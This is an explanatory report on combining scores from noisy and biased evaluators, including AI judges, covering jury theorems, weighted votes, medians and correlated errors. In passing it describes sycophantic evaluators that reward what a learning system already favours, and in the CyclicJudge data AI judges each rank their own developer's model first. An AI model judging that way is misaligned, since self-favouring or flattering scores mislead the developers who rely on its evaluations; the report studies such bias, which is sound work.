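# Aggregating noisy and biased evaluators: the assumptions under which the result converges to the truth

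## What evaluators report: true value, bias and noise

Aggregating judgements means asking several evaluators about the same thing and combining their answers into one. An evaluator here is any person or AI model that scores, labels or ranks items. Conference committees aggregate when they average referees' scores. AI developers constantly aggregate the grades that paid people or other models give a system's answers, and they use the combined grades to compare systems or train them. The rule for combining answers, called the aggregator, may be a plain average, a majority vote or a weighted method. People use aggregators in the hope that individual evaluators' errors will largely cancel.

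Ten people each score an AI system's answer to a tax question on a scale from 1 to 10. They give 9, 4, 7, 8, 5, 9, 6, 3, 8 and 6, which averages to 6.5. Suppose the answer deserves a 6. That is the item's true value, the correct score regardless of what the ten people think, and the closer the combined score is to it, the more accurate the combined score is. Here the average is half a point too high. This could be luck, since the average of ten scores that vary this widely will often be off by half a point. Or these ten people, and everyone like them, could score confident prose slightly too generously, in which case a hundred more of them would produce roughly 6.5 again. The ten scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

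### A model of one report

Much of the theory starts from an equation that keeps those two explanations apart. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, use it for AI systems that learn from the rewards evaluators give them:

report = true value + bias(evaluator, item) + noise

Noise is the part of the error that changes from one judgement to the next and averages to zero. Bias is the error that would remain if the same evaluator could judge the same item afresh many times and average the results. It depends on both the evaluator and the item, so one person can be fair on tax questions and generous on poems. In *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019) likewise define a crowd worker's bias on a question as the worker's expected error, which is positive when the worker tends to overestimate.

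Ghasemi and Crowley classify evaluators by their kind of bias. Truthful evaluators have a bias near zero. Sycophantic evaluators reward actions the learning system already favors, regardless of merit. Adversarial evaluators penalize better actions more heavily. These categories don't describe noise, so evaluators of any type can be erratic or consistent.

An evaluator's consistency is easy to measure, but it doesn't establish accuracy. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrated this with artificial data. Three simulated AI judges (models in the role of evaluator) score 120 written requests to a professor for more time, with four wordings of the instructions and five repeat runs of each. The repeat runs agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, and the combined scores correlated at 0.88 with simulated human ratings. Yet Kishore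 had given every judge a bias towards longer requests, worth 0.23 points per standard deviation of length, and none of the usual checks detected it. It appeared only in a regression of the gap between AI and human scores on length, which an analyst would run only if they already suspected length. Kishore chose the size of the bias, but the usual checks would miss any bias that all judges share, because it makes some items score consistently higher than others, just as real quality would.

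So it matters who holds a bias. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, divides each evaluator's bias into a part common to all evaluators, a part common to those on the same panel (because they had the same training, for instance) and a part specific to that evaluator. The first two parts are shared bias, meaning bias that many evaluators have in the same direction on the same items.

### What a plain average removes

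Let n evaluators score one item. Subtract the true value from the average of their reports, and what remains is B + E, the average of their biases plus the average of their noises. Its square is B² + 2BE + E². Now take the expectation over the noise. The middle term vanishes, because E is zero on average. In E², the products of two different evaluators' noises also vanish, provided that the noises are independent. That leaves n noise variances divided by n². If all evaluators are equally noisy:

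expected squared error = (average bias)² + noise variance / n

Correlated noise would put a floor under the last term too, a complication for later. With a shared bias of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4), the formula gives:

| Evaluators | Bias squared | Noise variance / n | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
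| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.254 |

The first few evaluators reduce the error most. Past the sixteenth, bias accounts for more of the mean squared error than noise does, and no number of evaluators brings the total below 0.25. Yet the average looks more trustworthy as evaluators are added, because its margin of error shrinks. With ten evaluators, the 95% margin is about 1.24 points, so an interval around 6.5 contains the true value of 6. With 1,000, the margin is 0.12 and the interval excludes the true value.

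Biases that evaluators do not share average out as the panel grows. Suppose each evaluator is drawn independently from a population whose biases on the item have mean β and variance τ². Over possible panels of n evaluators, the expected squared error of the average report is β² + (τ² + noise variance) / n. The error from individual differences in bias shrinks at the same rate as the error from noise, but adding evaluators does not reduce β², the error from the population's mean bias.

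This report uses "bias" and "noise" differently from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that bias is the average error and noise is the variability of error. An examiner who always marks two points below colleagues adds to noise in Kahneman's sense, because examiners differ from one another. This report calls the same examiner biased, because the error would remain however many times the examiner repeated the judgement. As Arbuzov notes, only the part of the error common to every evaluator counts as bias in Kahneman's terms.

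Some models of AI panels assume that competent judges have no bias. In *RoPoLL* (2026), a competent judge reports the true score plus noise with mean zero, and a corrupted judge reports something arbitrary. If no judge is corrupted, the plain average becomes more accurate at the standard rate as the panel grows. The derivation is sound, but it covers only the right-hand term of the formula above.

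### Labels instead of scores

Many evaluators report a label, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The usual description of such an evaluator is a confusion matrix, a table of error rates with a row for each true label and a column for each reported one. Each cell holds the probability of that report given that truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a way to estimate individual error rates in patient records even when the patient's true response is unavailable. With K labels the table has K² cells, but each row adds up to 1, so only K(K − 1) of them are free. That makes two for a yes-or-no question and twenty for a five-point scale. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, points out that a few hundred items leave each cell with only a handful of observations.

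An invented AI judge might look like this:

| | Reports "acceptable" | Reports "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Truly unacceptable | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The earlier model applies if the labels are coded as 1 and 0. On unacceptable answers, the truth is 0 and the judge's average report is 0.3, so the bias is +0.3 and the noise variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. On acceptable answers, the bias is −0.1 and the variance is 0.09. Bias and noise are calculated from the same cells, so one cannot change without the other.

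The bias also distorts the overall pass rate. If half of a system's answers are acceptable, this judge will pass 60% of all its answers. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can recover the true share: (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5. Those rates must be estimated, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that a set of human-labelled items is essential for the correction.

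The table is less detailed than bias(evaluator, item) because it treats all unacceptable answers alike. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists the lack of item-specific difficulty as a feature of the Dawid–Skene model. A judge that passes every long bad answer and fails every short one can have the same 0.3 in the table as a judge that errs at random. The difference is large in a panel of ten, because ten judges that favor long answers in this way will all be wrong about the same answers.

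### Biases that cancel and biases that do not

Bias does no harm if the goal is only to find the best item, each evaluator adds a personal constant to every score, and every evaluator scores every item. Each item's average then shifts by the same amount, the mean of the constants, so the ranking doesn't change.

Real evaluators only partly fit this description. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five AI models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and score one another from 1 to 10. Two of the judges gave these averages:

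| System scored | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 8.20 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.71 | 8.67 | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.62 | 7.91 | 1.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.58 | 6.90 | 1.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.16 | 6.09 | 1.07 |

If the judges differed only by a constant, the last column would be the same for every system, apart from noise. It is about 1.7 for three systems and just over 1 for GPT-5.2 and Qwen. Most of the gap between the judges is a constant offset, which would not affect a ranking. The rest is enough for each judge to rank its own model first, and the scores do not show which judge is wrong.

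Offsets can cause errors once evaluators score different items. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give an example in which two reviewers score one paper each. The lenient reviewer's scores all lie between 0.6 and 1 and the strict one's between 0 and 0.4, so the lenient reviewer's paper always scores higher, regardless of quality. They proved that no deterministic rule for picking the better paper is guaranteed to beat a coin toss under every possible miscalibration. A randomised rule does beat it if it favours the higher-scored paper with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores, though the advantage can be tiny. Wang and Shah regard real miscalibration as far more complex than a constant offset, so estimating each reviewer's offset and subtracting it may not fully correct it. They cite a programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference who tried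 such corrections and found them harmful.

When the organiser controls who scores what, a balanced rota works better. Zhu and colleagues rotate judges so that each appears equally often, which cancels their average offsets without every judge having to score every response. With five judge calls per question, a single randomly chosen judge gave a different top system from the full panel in 51% of repetitions, compared with 20% for the rota.

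Offsets also matter when a score's absolute level is used, as with a pass mark. Kishore computes one reliability coefficient for ranking requests and another for using the absolute level of their scores. For a single run of one simulated judge with one wording, the coefficient is 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for absolute level.

A bias that depends on the item survives all of these arrangements unless it happens to differ between evaluators and average out. It is also easy to overlook, because its mean across items can be small. In *PsychAgent* (2026), an AI judge of counselling systems differed from one human rater by only −0.022 on average, but by −0.170 on one system. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) offers a cleaner example of a distorted comparison. An AI judge gave outputs produced with GPT models 3.85 where people gave 3.52, and outputs produced with Claude models 3.56 where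 people gave 3.40. If the judge had overrated both by 0.16, the bias would have cancelled out of the comparison, but it overrated the GPT outputs by a further 0.17, which widened their lead from 0.12 to 0.29.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), a study of hate speech, uses a statistical model that gives each rater one constant for severity and a separate term for each survey question. Nine AI models differed from human raters both in overall severity and in how they treated particular questions. When the scale was based on the AI models' own ratings, their threshold for calling a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal, relative to the milder questions, was much higher than people's, a difference that a single constant per model could not correct.

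The constant part of a panel's error, which can be corrected by subtracting an average, was small in the only large-scale measurement of it. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared 32 AI judges with the answers of 100 people per question on three language-inference tasks. A constant displacement accounted for 11.3%, 4.8% and 0.1% of the panel's squared error, and the rest varied from question to question. Their target was the spread of human answers rather than a single true value, but the proportions suggest that subtracting an average may not be enough.

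### Three kinds of convergence

An aggregate converges to the truth if its error goes to zero as some quantity grows. Theorems differ in which quantity grows, and a result for one quantity does not carry over to another.

In the classical case, the number of evaluators per item grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that, in the theorem Condorcet published in 1785, the share of correct votes approaches the individual voter's chance of being right, by the law of large numbers. For numerical scores, noise contributes a variance of noise variance / n to the average of n evaluators, and this shrinks to zero as n grows. The average approaches the true value only if the average bias is zero.

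Having each evaluator rate more items gives the aggregator better information about the evaluators but doesn't change the panel itself. Ahn proves that a method which infers each judge's reliability from the ratings is less accurate than an ideal aggregator that knows the judges' true parameters, by a gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of items. Even the ideal aggregator is not perfectly accurate. With five noisy judges, a million items let the aggregator weight the scores as well as possible, but each item still has only five noisy scores. The proof also assumes that judges err independently once an item's quality is given, so it doesn't cover shared bias.

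Adding audits means checking more of the reports against a signal that does not depend on the evaluators, such as a calculation or a safety rule. Ghasemi and Crowley show that if biased evaluators do worse on these checks than truthful ones by a fixed margin, their combined weight shrinks exponentially with the number of audits. The remaining error comes from the noise of the truthful evaluators. Suppose eight of ten evaluators have a bias of 0.625 and two have none, each with a noise variance of 4 as before. All ten together have an average bias of 0.5 and an expected squared error of 0.65. The two truthful ones have no bias but an expected squared error of 4 / 2 = 2, so perfect auditing makes the answer on a single item worse. Auditing helps when the noise can average out in other ways, as in Ghasemi and Crowley's setting, where a learning system faces the same choice repeatedly.

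All three kinds presuppose a truth to converge to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the controversial philosophical premise of jury theorems. The premise is that some fact makes an answer correct, regardless of who votes, how they deliberate and how the votes are counted. The fact may be logical, empirical or normative. It can even be a standard that a society constructed, provided the society did so before the vote.

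Often a question is too vague to have a true value. Ten people who score an answer for "quality" may disagree because some grade its accuracy and others its usefulness, and their average has no true value to approach until someone settles which is meant. (Questions that have no single correct answer even after clarification need separate treatment.) The evaluators' consensus can't substitute for the missing true value. Zhu and colleagues use the mean of their five-judge panel as the reference, and they say explicitly that this target includes any bias common to all five. Scores can therefore converge to the target perfectly and still be wrong about the answers.

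## Averages and majority votes

A majority vote on a yes-or-no question can converge to the truth even when the evaluators' average bias is not zero, which a plain average cannot do. Suppose an answer is acceptable and each evaluator says so with probability 0.7. If "acceptable" is coded as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0, each evaluator has a bias of −0.3. The majority in a large panel will still almost always be right, because the share of correct votes only has to exceed one half.

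### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's theorem assumes that evaluators are independent and competent. Independence means that whether one evaluator is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Competence means that every evaluator is right with the same probability p, greater than one half. If both assumptions hold, the probability that a majority is right increases and tends to 1 as evaluators are added two at a time, which keeps their number odd and avoids ties.

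The limit is easy to prove with Chebyshev's inequality. Among n evaluators, the share of correct votes has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. The majority is wrong only if that share falls below one half, which is at least p − ½ below its mean. By the inequality, the probability of such a deviation is at most p(1 − p) / [n(p − ½)²], which goes to zero as n grows. For p = 0.7, the bound is 5.25/n. The true error probability shrinks much faster. The majority is correct 90% of the time with nine evaluators and 94% with thirteen.

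To see why accuracy rises at every step, add two evaluators to an odd panel of n. They change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. They may rescue a wrong decision or spoil a right one, and the odds of a rescue against a spoiling are p to 1 − p. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, work this out as a formula:

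accuracy with n + 2 = accuracy with n + (2p − 1) × C(n, (n+1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((n+1)/2)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k evaluators out of n. Only the factor 2p − 1 can be negative, so at every step accuracy rises if p is above one half and falls if p is below it. At p = 0.3, the majority vote of nine evaluators is right only 10% of the time.

Condorcet took the result as an argument for wide participation, according to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020). Dietrich and Spiekermann think the result is implausibly strong, and they blame the independence premise. If 100,000 voters were each right with probability 0.51, their majority would be right with probability 0.99999999987, so any modern democracy would be practically infallible on yes-or-no questions of fact.

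### Errors with a common cause

Evaluators who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, a government asks a group of economists at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming, and doesn't let them talk to each other. They all read the same evidence about the banks, and if it makes the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong. Learning that one economist is wrong therefore makes it more likely that the evidence was misleading and that the others are wrong too. Shared theories have the same effect, as would weather that gave everyone a headache.

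The standard fix is to require independence only conditional on certain facts. These may be just the correct answer, or may also include the evidence and everything else that influences several evaluators. Given any possible state of these facts, evaluators must err independently, and each must be right with the same probability above one half. The resulting theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Conditional Jury Theorem, has the same conclusion as Condorcet's.

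In this version, being right more than half the time overall is no longer enough. Suppose each AI judge on a panel passes 95% of acceptable answers and 60% of unacceptable ones. If half of the answers are acceptable, each judge is right 67.5% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time on unacceptable answers. The majority of a large panel would therefore pass nearly every answer and be right only about half the time.

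Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and better-than-chance accuracy are each plausible for some choice of facts, but almost never for the same one. Independence is believable only if the facts include nearly all the common causes. But adding facts narrows the description of each item, and some narrow descriptions will fit items that most people get wrong. For example, jurors may judge most defendants correctly and still convict nearly every innocent person who looks just like the murderer on the security footage. If the facts leave out the resemblance, the jurors beat chance on average, but their errors are correlated because the footage misleads them all. Including the resemblance may make their errors independent, but each juror is then usually wrong in such cases.

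The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one possible exception, in which each evaluator produces new evidence. Doctors who each run a separate test for a virus add information, whereas ten people who read the same chatbot answer only interpret the same information. Even the doctors' tests could all fail for a common reason, such as the patient's unusual physiology.

### Where the accuracy of a majority stops rising

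Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem still assumes that evaluators are independent given all the common causes, but it relaxes the competence assumption. Evaluators may do worse than chance on some items, as long as they do better than chance by the same margin at least as often. For example, an accuracy of 0.7 must be at least as common as an accuracy of 0.3, and the same must hold for every pair of accuracies equally far from one half. They call this a tendency to competence. All evaluators must still have the same accuracy on any given item.

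Under these premises larger panels are never worse, but they are not infallible either. On each item separately, the law of large numbers drives the majority to the right answer if accuracy there is above one half and to the wrong answer if it is below. At exactly one half the majority remains a coin toss. So as the panel grows:

accuracy of the majority → share of items with accuracy above ½ + half the share of items with accuracy exactly ½

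Two hypothetical panels illustrate this. Each judges a set of items, of which 80% are easy and 20% are misleading. The first panel's evaluators are right with probability 0.7 on easy items and 0.3 on misleading ones. The second panel's evaluators are more accurate on both, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4.

| Evaluators | Accuracy 0.7 / 0.3 | Accuracy 0.8 / 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
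| 3 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.838 |
| 13 | 0.76 | 0.840 |
| 101 | 0.80 | 0.804 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both panels converge to the same limit because their evaluators beat chance on the same 80% of items. The 0.7/0.3 panel approaches the limit from below, while the 0.8/0.4 panel rises above it, peaks at 13 evaluators and then declines towards it. The 0.8/0.4 panel violates the tendency to competence because its evaluators have an accuracy of 0.4 on a fifth of the items and 0.6 on none.

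The formula for adding two evaluators explains the timing of the peak. Apart from a counting factor common to all items, each further pair multiplies the gain on easy items by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the loss on misleading items by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The gains start out much larger but shrink faster, and after the thirteenth evaluator the losses exceed them. A small panel already gets nearly all the easy items right, and it also gets the misleading ones right fairly often by luck, which happens less as evaluators are added.

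As a panel grows, the accuracy of its majority vote can rise at first and then fall below that of a single evaluator. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives a case where each evaluator has an accuracy of 0.9 on 70% of items and 0.4 on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 0.75 with one vote to 0.79 with five, then falls towards 0.70 as more votes are added. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's most extreme example, individual accuracy is 0.99 on half of the problems and 0.49 on the other half. One person has an overall accuracy of 0.74, while a very large group has an accuracy of 0.50.

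A pilot study with a few panel sizes cannot establish what accuracy a majority vote approaches as the panel grows. Liu proved that no fixed, finite set of panel sizes determines this limit unless one assumes something about how evaluator accuracy varies between items. The difficulty arises with items on which accuracy is near one half. A majority of nine evaluators is right about 52% of the time if each has an accuracy of 0.51, and about 48% if each has an accuracy of 0.49. These rates are hard to tell apart in a sample, but as the panel grows, the first approaches 1 and the second approaches 0.

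A rule that considers the size of the majority could improve on a simple majority vote in the first of the two invented panels, but not in the second. In a large 0.8/0.4 panel, easy items split the votes about 80 to 20 with the majority right, and misleading items split them about 60 to 40 with the majority wrong. An aggregator that knew these accuracies could accept the large majorities, reverse the small ones and be right nearly every time. In the 0.7/0.3 panel, however, a 70 to 30 split in favour of "yes" may come from an easy item whose answer is yes or a misleading item whose answer is no. Statisticians say that the truth is not identifiable here, because two different truths would produce the same votes. The best available guess is still the majority's, with an accuracy of 0.80.

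Repeated answers from one AI model are a good test of these assumptions, because separate runs on the same question are almost guaranteed to be independent given the item. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Repeating the whole procedure in separate sessions barely changed how often the model solved a given problem, and the leftover correlation was about 0.0007. But the accuracy of the most common answer levelled off at 0.45 after about 64 answers, even though a correct answer appeared among the 256 for 88% of the problems. It levelled off because the model was not competent on every problem. Newer models would level off much higher on these problems, but for the same reason.

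There is also some direct evidence that voting hurts on hard items. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), taking the majority of a model's repeated answers helped on easy questions and made no difference or did harm on hard ones. The overall effect was positive only because easy questions dominated the sample, so the harm was visible only after sorting by difficulty. *STRIVE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for different AI evaluators. On 15 of 30 items, fewer than half of the six stronger configurations matched the human answer, and on five items all eleven configurations tested missed it. Correlated errors add to the problem when a panel combines different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority vote of nine AI judges was 72% accurate, compared with the roughly 94% that Condorcet's theorem predicts.

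The limit affects which improvements to a panel are worthwhile. Under Condorcet's premises, enough evaluators make up for almost any lack of skill. Under the weaker premises, a clearer rubric that raises accuracy on some items from 0.45 to 0.55 changes a large panel's verdict on those items from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. Raising accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 on easy items makes no practical difference to a large panel's verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend deliberation on similar grounds, because discussion creates common causes but may also turn misleading items into easy ones.

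### More than two answers

When there are more than two possible answers, the one with the most votes wins, even without a majority. List and Goodin showed in 2001 that evaluators then only need to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any one wrong answer. If each evaluator chooses the correct answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time, a large panel converges on the correct answer. If all the errors go to one wrong answer, that answer gets about 60% of the votes and a large panel almost always chooses it. Liu uses the same contrast to show that with more than two answers, an evaluator's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a panel does.

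In Bay and Yearick's data, more than half of the model's answers were right on only 20% of the problems, yet its most common answer was right on 45%. More than half of the vote's success therefore came from problems on which most answers were wrong but differed from each other. Errors can't scatter this way when AI judges choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", because all errors on an item fall on the same label.

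### Evaluators of unequal accuracy

The results so far assume that every evaluator has the same accuracy on a given item. If accuracies differ but errors are independent, the majority's accuracy still converges to one under fairly mild conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it suffices that everyone's accuracy exceeds one half by some fixed amount. It even suffices that the average accuracy stays above one half by a fixed amount as the panel grows, so many evaluators can be worse than chance. It is not enough for everyone's accuracy to be above one half, because if each new evaluator is weaker than the last and their accuracies approach one half quickly, the majority's accuracy can also decline towards one half.

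*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes a famous special case, the "miracle of aggregation", in which a small informed fraction of voters is always right and everyone else tosses a coin. With 10,000 voters, 200 of them informed, the coin-tossers' votes nearly cancel and the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a popular misconception lowers the uninformed voters' accuracy from 50% to 48%, the average accuracy of all voters drops from 0.51 to 0.49, and the majority is right only about 3% of the time.

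When evaluators differ in accuracy, adding more of them does not always improve the majority vote. If one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others who are each right 60% of the time are added, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two can outvote the expert. It would take 41 evaluators with an accuracy of 0.6 to do as well as the expert alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work by Karotkin and Paroush, that a committee may therefore have a best size, beyond which further members make it less accurate.

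Unequal accuracy does not by itself make a majority vote worse, though. The panel of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 has an average accuracy of 0.7 and reaches 79%, slightly more than the 78% that three evaluators with 0.7 each would reach. *More, better or different?* (2024) explains that a mixed panel with a given average must contain some members above that average, and their influence more than offsets that of the weaker ones. This requires the average to exceed one half by a margin that shrinks as the panel grows. The expert's panel got worse because the newcomers lowered the average and the equal vote gave no extra weight to the expert's greater accuracy.

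### The best weights when accuracies are known

If the accuracies are known, equal votes are usually a mistake. Suppose that evaluator i is right with probability p_i whichever answer is true, that evaluators err independently given the truth, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" from this evaluator multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by p_i / (1 − p_i), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The likelier answer is then the one with the larger total weight behind it, where

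weight of evaluator i = log[p_i / (1 − p_i)]

This log-odds rule chooses the more likely answer, and no rule can do better, so the weights are optimal under these assumptions. Nitzan and Paroush proved this in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman in 1984. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) extended the proof to evaluators who skip some items.

Under log-odds weighting, an evaluator with an accuracy of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.41, while 0.7 gets 0.85 and 0.9 gets 2.20. An accuracy of 0.5, equivalent to tossing a coin, gets zero. An accuracy of 0.3 gets −0.85, so the rule counts this person's "no" as a "yes", and their votes are as informative as those of someone with an accuracy of 0.7. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) works through a panel with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A simple majority is right 82% of the time.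 Under log-odds weights, the best evaluator's 2.20 exceeds the other four weights combined, so the rule ignores the others and is right 90% of the time. If a fourth evaluator with an accuracy of 0.6 joins, the other five can outvote the best evaluator, but only if they all agree. This raises accuracy only from 0.900 to 0.902.

For equally accurate evaluators, the rule reduces to a simple majority, and the strength of the evidence depends only on the difference in votes between the two sides. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 AI advisers, each with an accuracy of 0.7. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but after an 8–6 split the probability that it is right is only 84.5%. Six votes on each side cancel, so the split is only as strong as the evidence from two advisers who agree.

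Evaluators are often more accurate on one kind of item than the other, and then a "yes" and a "no" from the same evaluator should get different weights. The invented AI judge of the previous section passed 90% of acceptable answers and 30% of unacceptable ones. It is three times as likely to pass an acceptable answer as an unacceptable one, so its "yes" gets a weight of log 3 = 1.10. It is seven times as likely to fail an unacceptable answer as an acceptable one (70% against 10%), so its "no" gets a weight of log 7 = 1.95. If acceptable answers are more common than unacceptable ones, the rule also needs a constant in favour of "yes".

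Weights don't have to be exact. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that many sets of weights produce the same decisions, and that with five evaluators there are only seven distinct weighted majority rules. Estimating the accuracies when nobody knows the true answers is harder. But even knowing the accuracies perfectly doesn't fix the errors on misleading items if each accuracy is an average over all items. In the 0.7/0.3 panel, every evaluator has an overall accuracy of 0.62, so the log-odds weights are equal and the limit is still 0.80. Each evaluator's weight should be positive on easy items and negative on misleading ones, but the aggregator doesn't know which items are which.

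### Mean and median

For numerical scores, the main alternative to the average is the median, the middle score after sorting. A majority vote is the median of labels coded as 1 and 0. The ten scores for the tax answer in the previous section have a mean and median of 6.5. If a typing error turns one of the 9s into a 90, the mean rises to 14.6 but the median stays at 6.5.

As the panel grows, the mean and the median can approach different values. The mean approaches the true value if the expected error is zero, and the median does if scores above the truth and scores below it each have a probability of less than one half. Neither condition implies the other. If the true score is 6 and 60% of evaluators say 5, 30% say 7 and 10% say 9, the mean is 6 but the median is 5. If instead 45% say 7, 20% say 6 and 35% say 5, the median is 6 but the mean is 6.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy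 describes a jury theorem for grades that Morreau proved in 2021. If evaluators grade independently and with the same probabilities, the chance that the median grade is correct approaches 1 as the panel grows, provided that the difference between the chances of overrating and underrating is smaller than the chance of being exactly right. The second example meets this condition, because the difference is 0.10 and the chance of being right is 0.20. The condition is hardest to meet at the ends of a scale, where evaluators can err in only one direction.

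When evaluators are unbiased and their noise is normally distributed, the mean is the better choice. In a large panel, the median then needs about 157 scores to be as steady as the mean of 100. The reason to use the median is that scores are occasionally far off. *RoPoLL* proves that if any judge has some chance of failing, and nothing limits how far off the failed scores are, the mean's bias has no upper bound, however large the panel. On two benchmarks, software could not extract valid scores from 0.6% and 3.4% of AI judges' outputs on average, and recorded zeros instead. For the smallest judge, the failure rate reached 33% on one benchmark.

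Real scales are bounded, which reduces the median's advantage over the mean. Suppose that the true score is 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, that 30% of a very large panel always says 10, and that the rest are unbiased with normally distributed noise. The mean is 7.2. Half of all scores lie below the median, and these all come from the unbiased 70%, so the median lies above about 71% (50/70) of the unbiased scores. If their noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the median is about 6.3, much closer to the true score than the mean is. If the standard deviation is 2, the median is about 7.1, barely better than the mean. The median therefore limits the error caused by a biased minority but does not remove it, and the remaining error grows with the noise of the unbiased evaluators.

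Scores with several parts need more care, because each number can lie within the scale while the combination is unusual. For example, a judge might rate accuracy 0 and clarity 5 when both deserve 2.5. *RoPoLL* treats each judge's scores as a single point and uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. In tests with 13 AI judges and deliberately corrupted scores, this reduced error by about 19% compared with the mean when the corruption produced unusual combinations, and by far more when it produced scores well outside the scale. Panels of three can tolerate only one corrupted judge.

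When more than half of the panel shares a bias, the median can be worse than the mean. If 60% of the evaluators in the example always say 10, the mean is 8.4 and the median is 10. No rule that uses only the scores is guaranteed to find the true score of 6, because the same scores could occur if the item deserved a 10 and a minority underrated it.

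## Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

When evaluators' errors are correlated, adding evaluators lowers the error of their average only as far as a floor. Suppose that n evaluators' errors all have variance v, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is then the n variances plus a covariance of rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

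variance of the average error = (v / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent evaluators would have an error variance of v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent evaluators whose average would be just as steady:

effective number of votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The reciprocal of the effective number of votes is r + (1 − r)/n, where r is the correlation between evaluators' errors and n is the number of evaluators. The second term shrinks as the panel grows but stays above zero, so for any positive correlation below 1, the effective number stays below 1/r.

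| Evaluators | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Limit (1/r) | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 between evaluators' errors is far too small to detect in a few hundred items, yet it makes 100 evaluators equivalent to about 50 independent ones. Some pairs of evaluators are more correlated than others, but if all evaluators have the same error variance, the effective number is the same as if every pair had the mean correlation.

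An evaluator's error varies from item to item because of noise and because the evaluator's bias differs between items. Evaluators who work separately usually have independent noise, so most of the correlation between their errors comes from item-specific bias that they share. A shared bias that is the same on every item doesn't affect the correlation. The effective number of votes therefore measures how little the average's error varies across items, which is only part of its accuracy.

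### Nine judges from seven developers

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the formula to nine AI judges, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. In the main task, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. The study used 1,000 items per dataset, drawn equally from those with low, moderate and high disagreement among the human labels.

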